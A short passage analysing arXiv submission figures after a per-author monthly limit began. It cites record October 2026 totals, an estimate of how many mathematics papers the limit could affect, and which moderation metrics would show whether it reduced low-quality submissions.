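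Total submissions did not fall in the first month of the limit. By 23 October arXiv had received 31,672, 14% more than in the whole of October 2025, and Contaldi found that the daily rate was at least as high as in September. The final count for October was a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. This was 4.4% more than in September, and extra weekdays don't explain the increase, because both months had 22.

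Contaldi had expected the limit to make only a modest difference. He reasoned that it could have displaced a posted paper only if one of its authors appeared on three or more papers that month. In mathematics in September 2026, 23.5% of papers met this condition, and many of those had co-authors who could have submitted instead. The true share could be slightly higher than his figure, because refused submissions also count towards the limit but do not appear in public records. He did not repeat the calculation for computer science, where the share may be higher because large groups often put a senior researcher's name on many papers.

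October's total might have been higher without the limit, but one month is too short to tell. The total is also a poor test of Dietterich's argument, which was about low-quality papers and delays. If a few heavy submitters sent fewer bad papers while thousands of other people sent one each, moderators' work could have become easier even as the total rose. The number of support tickets, the refusal rate and the time papers spend on hold would show whether that happened.
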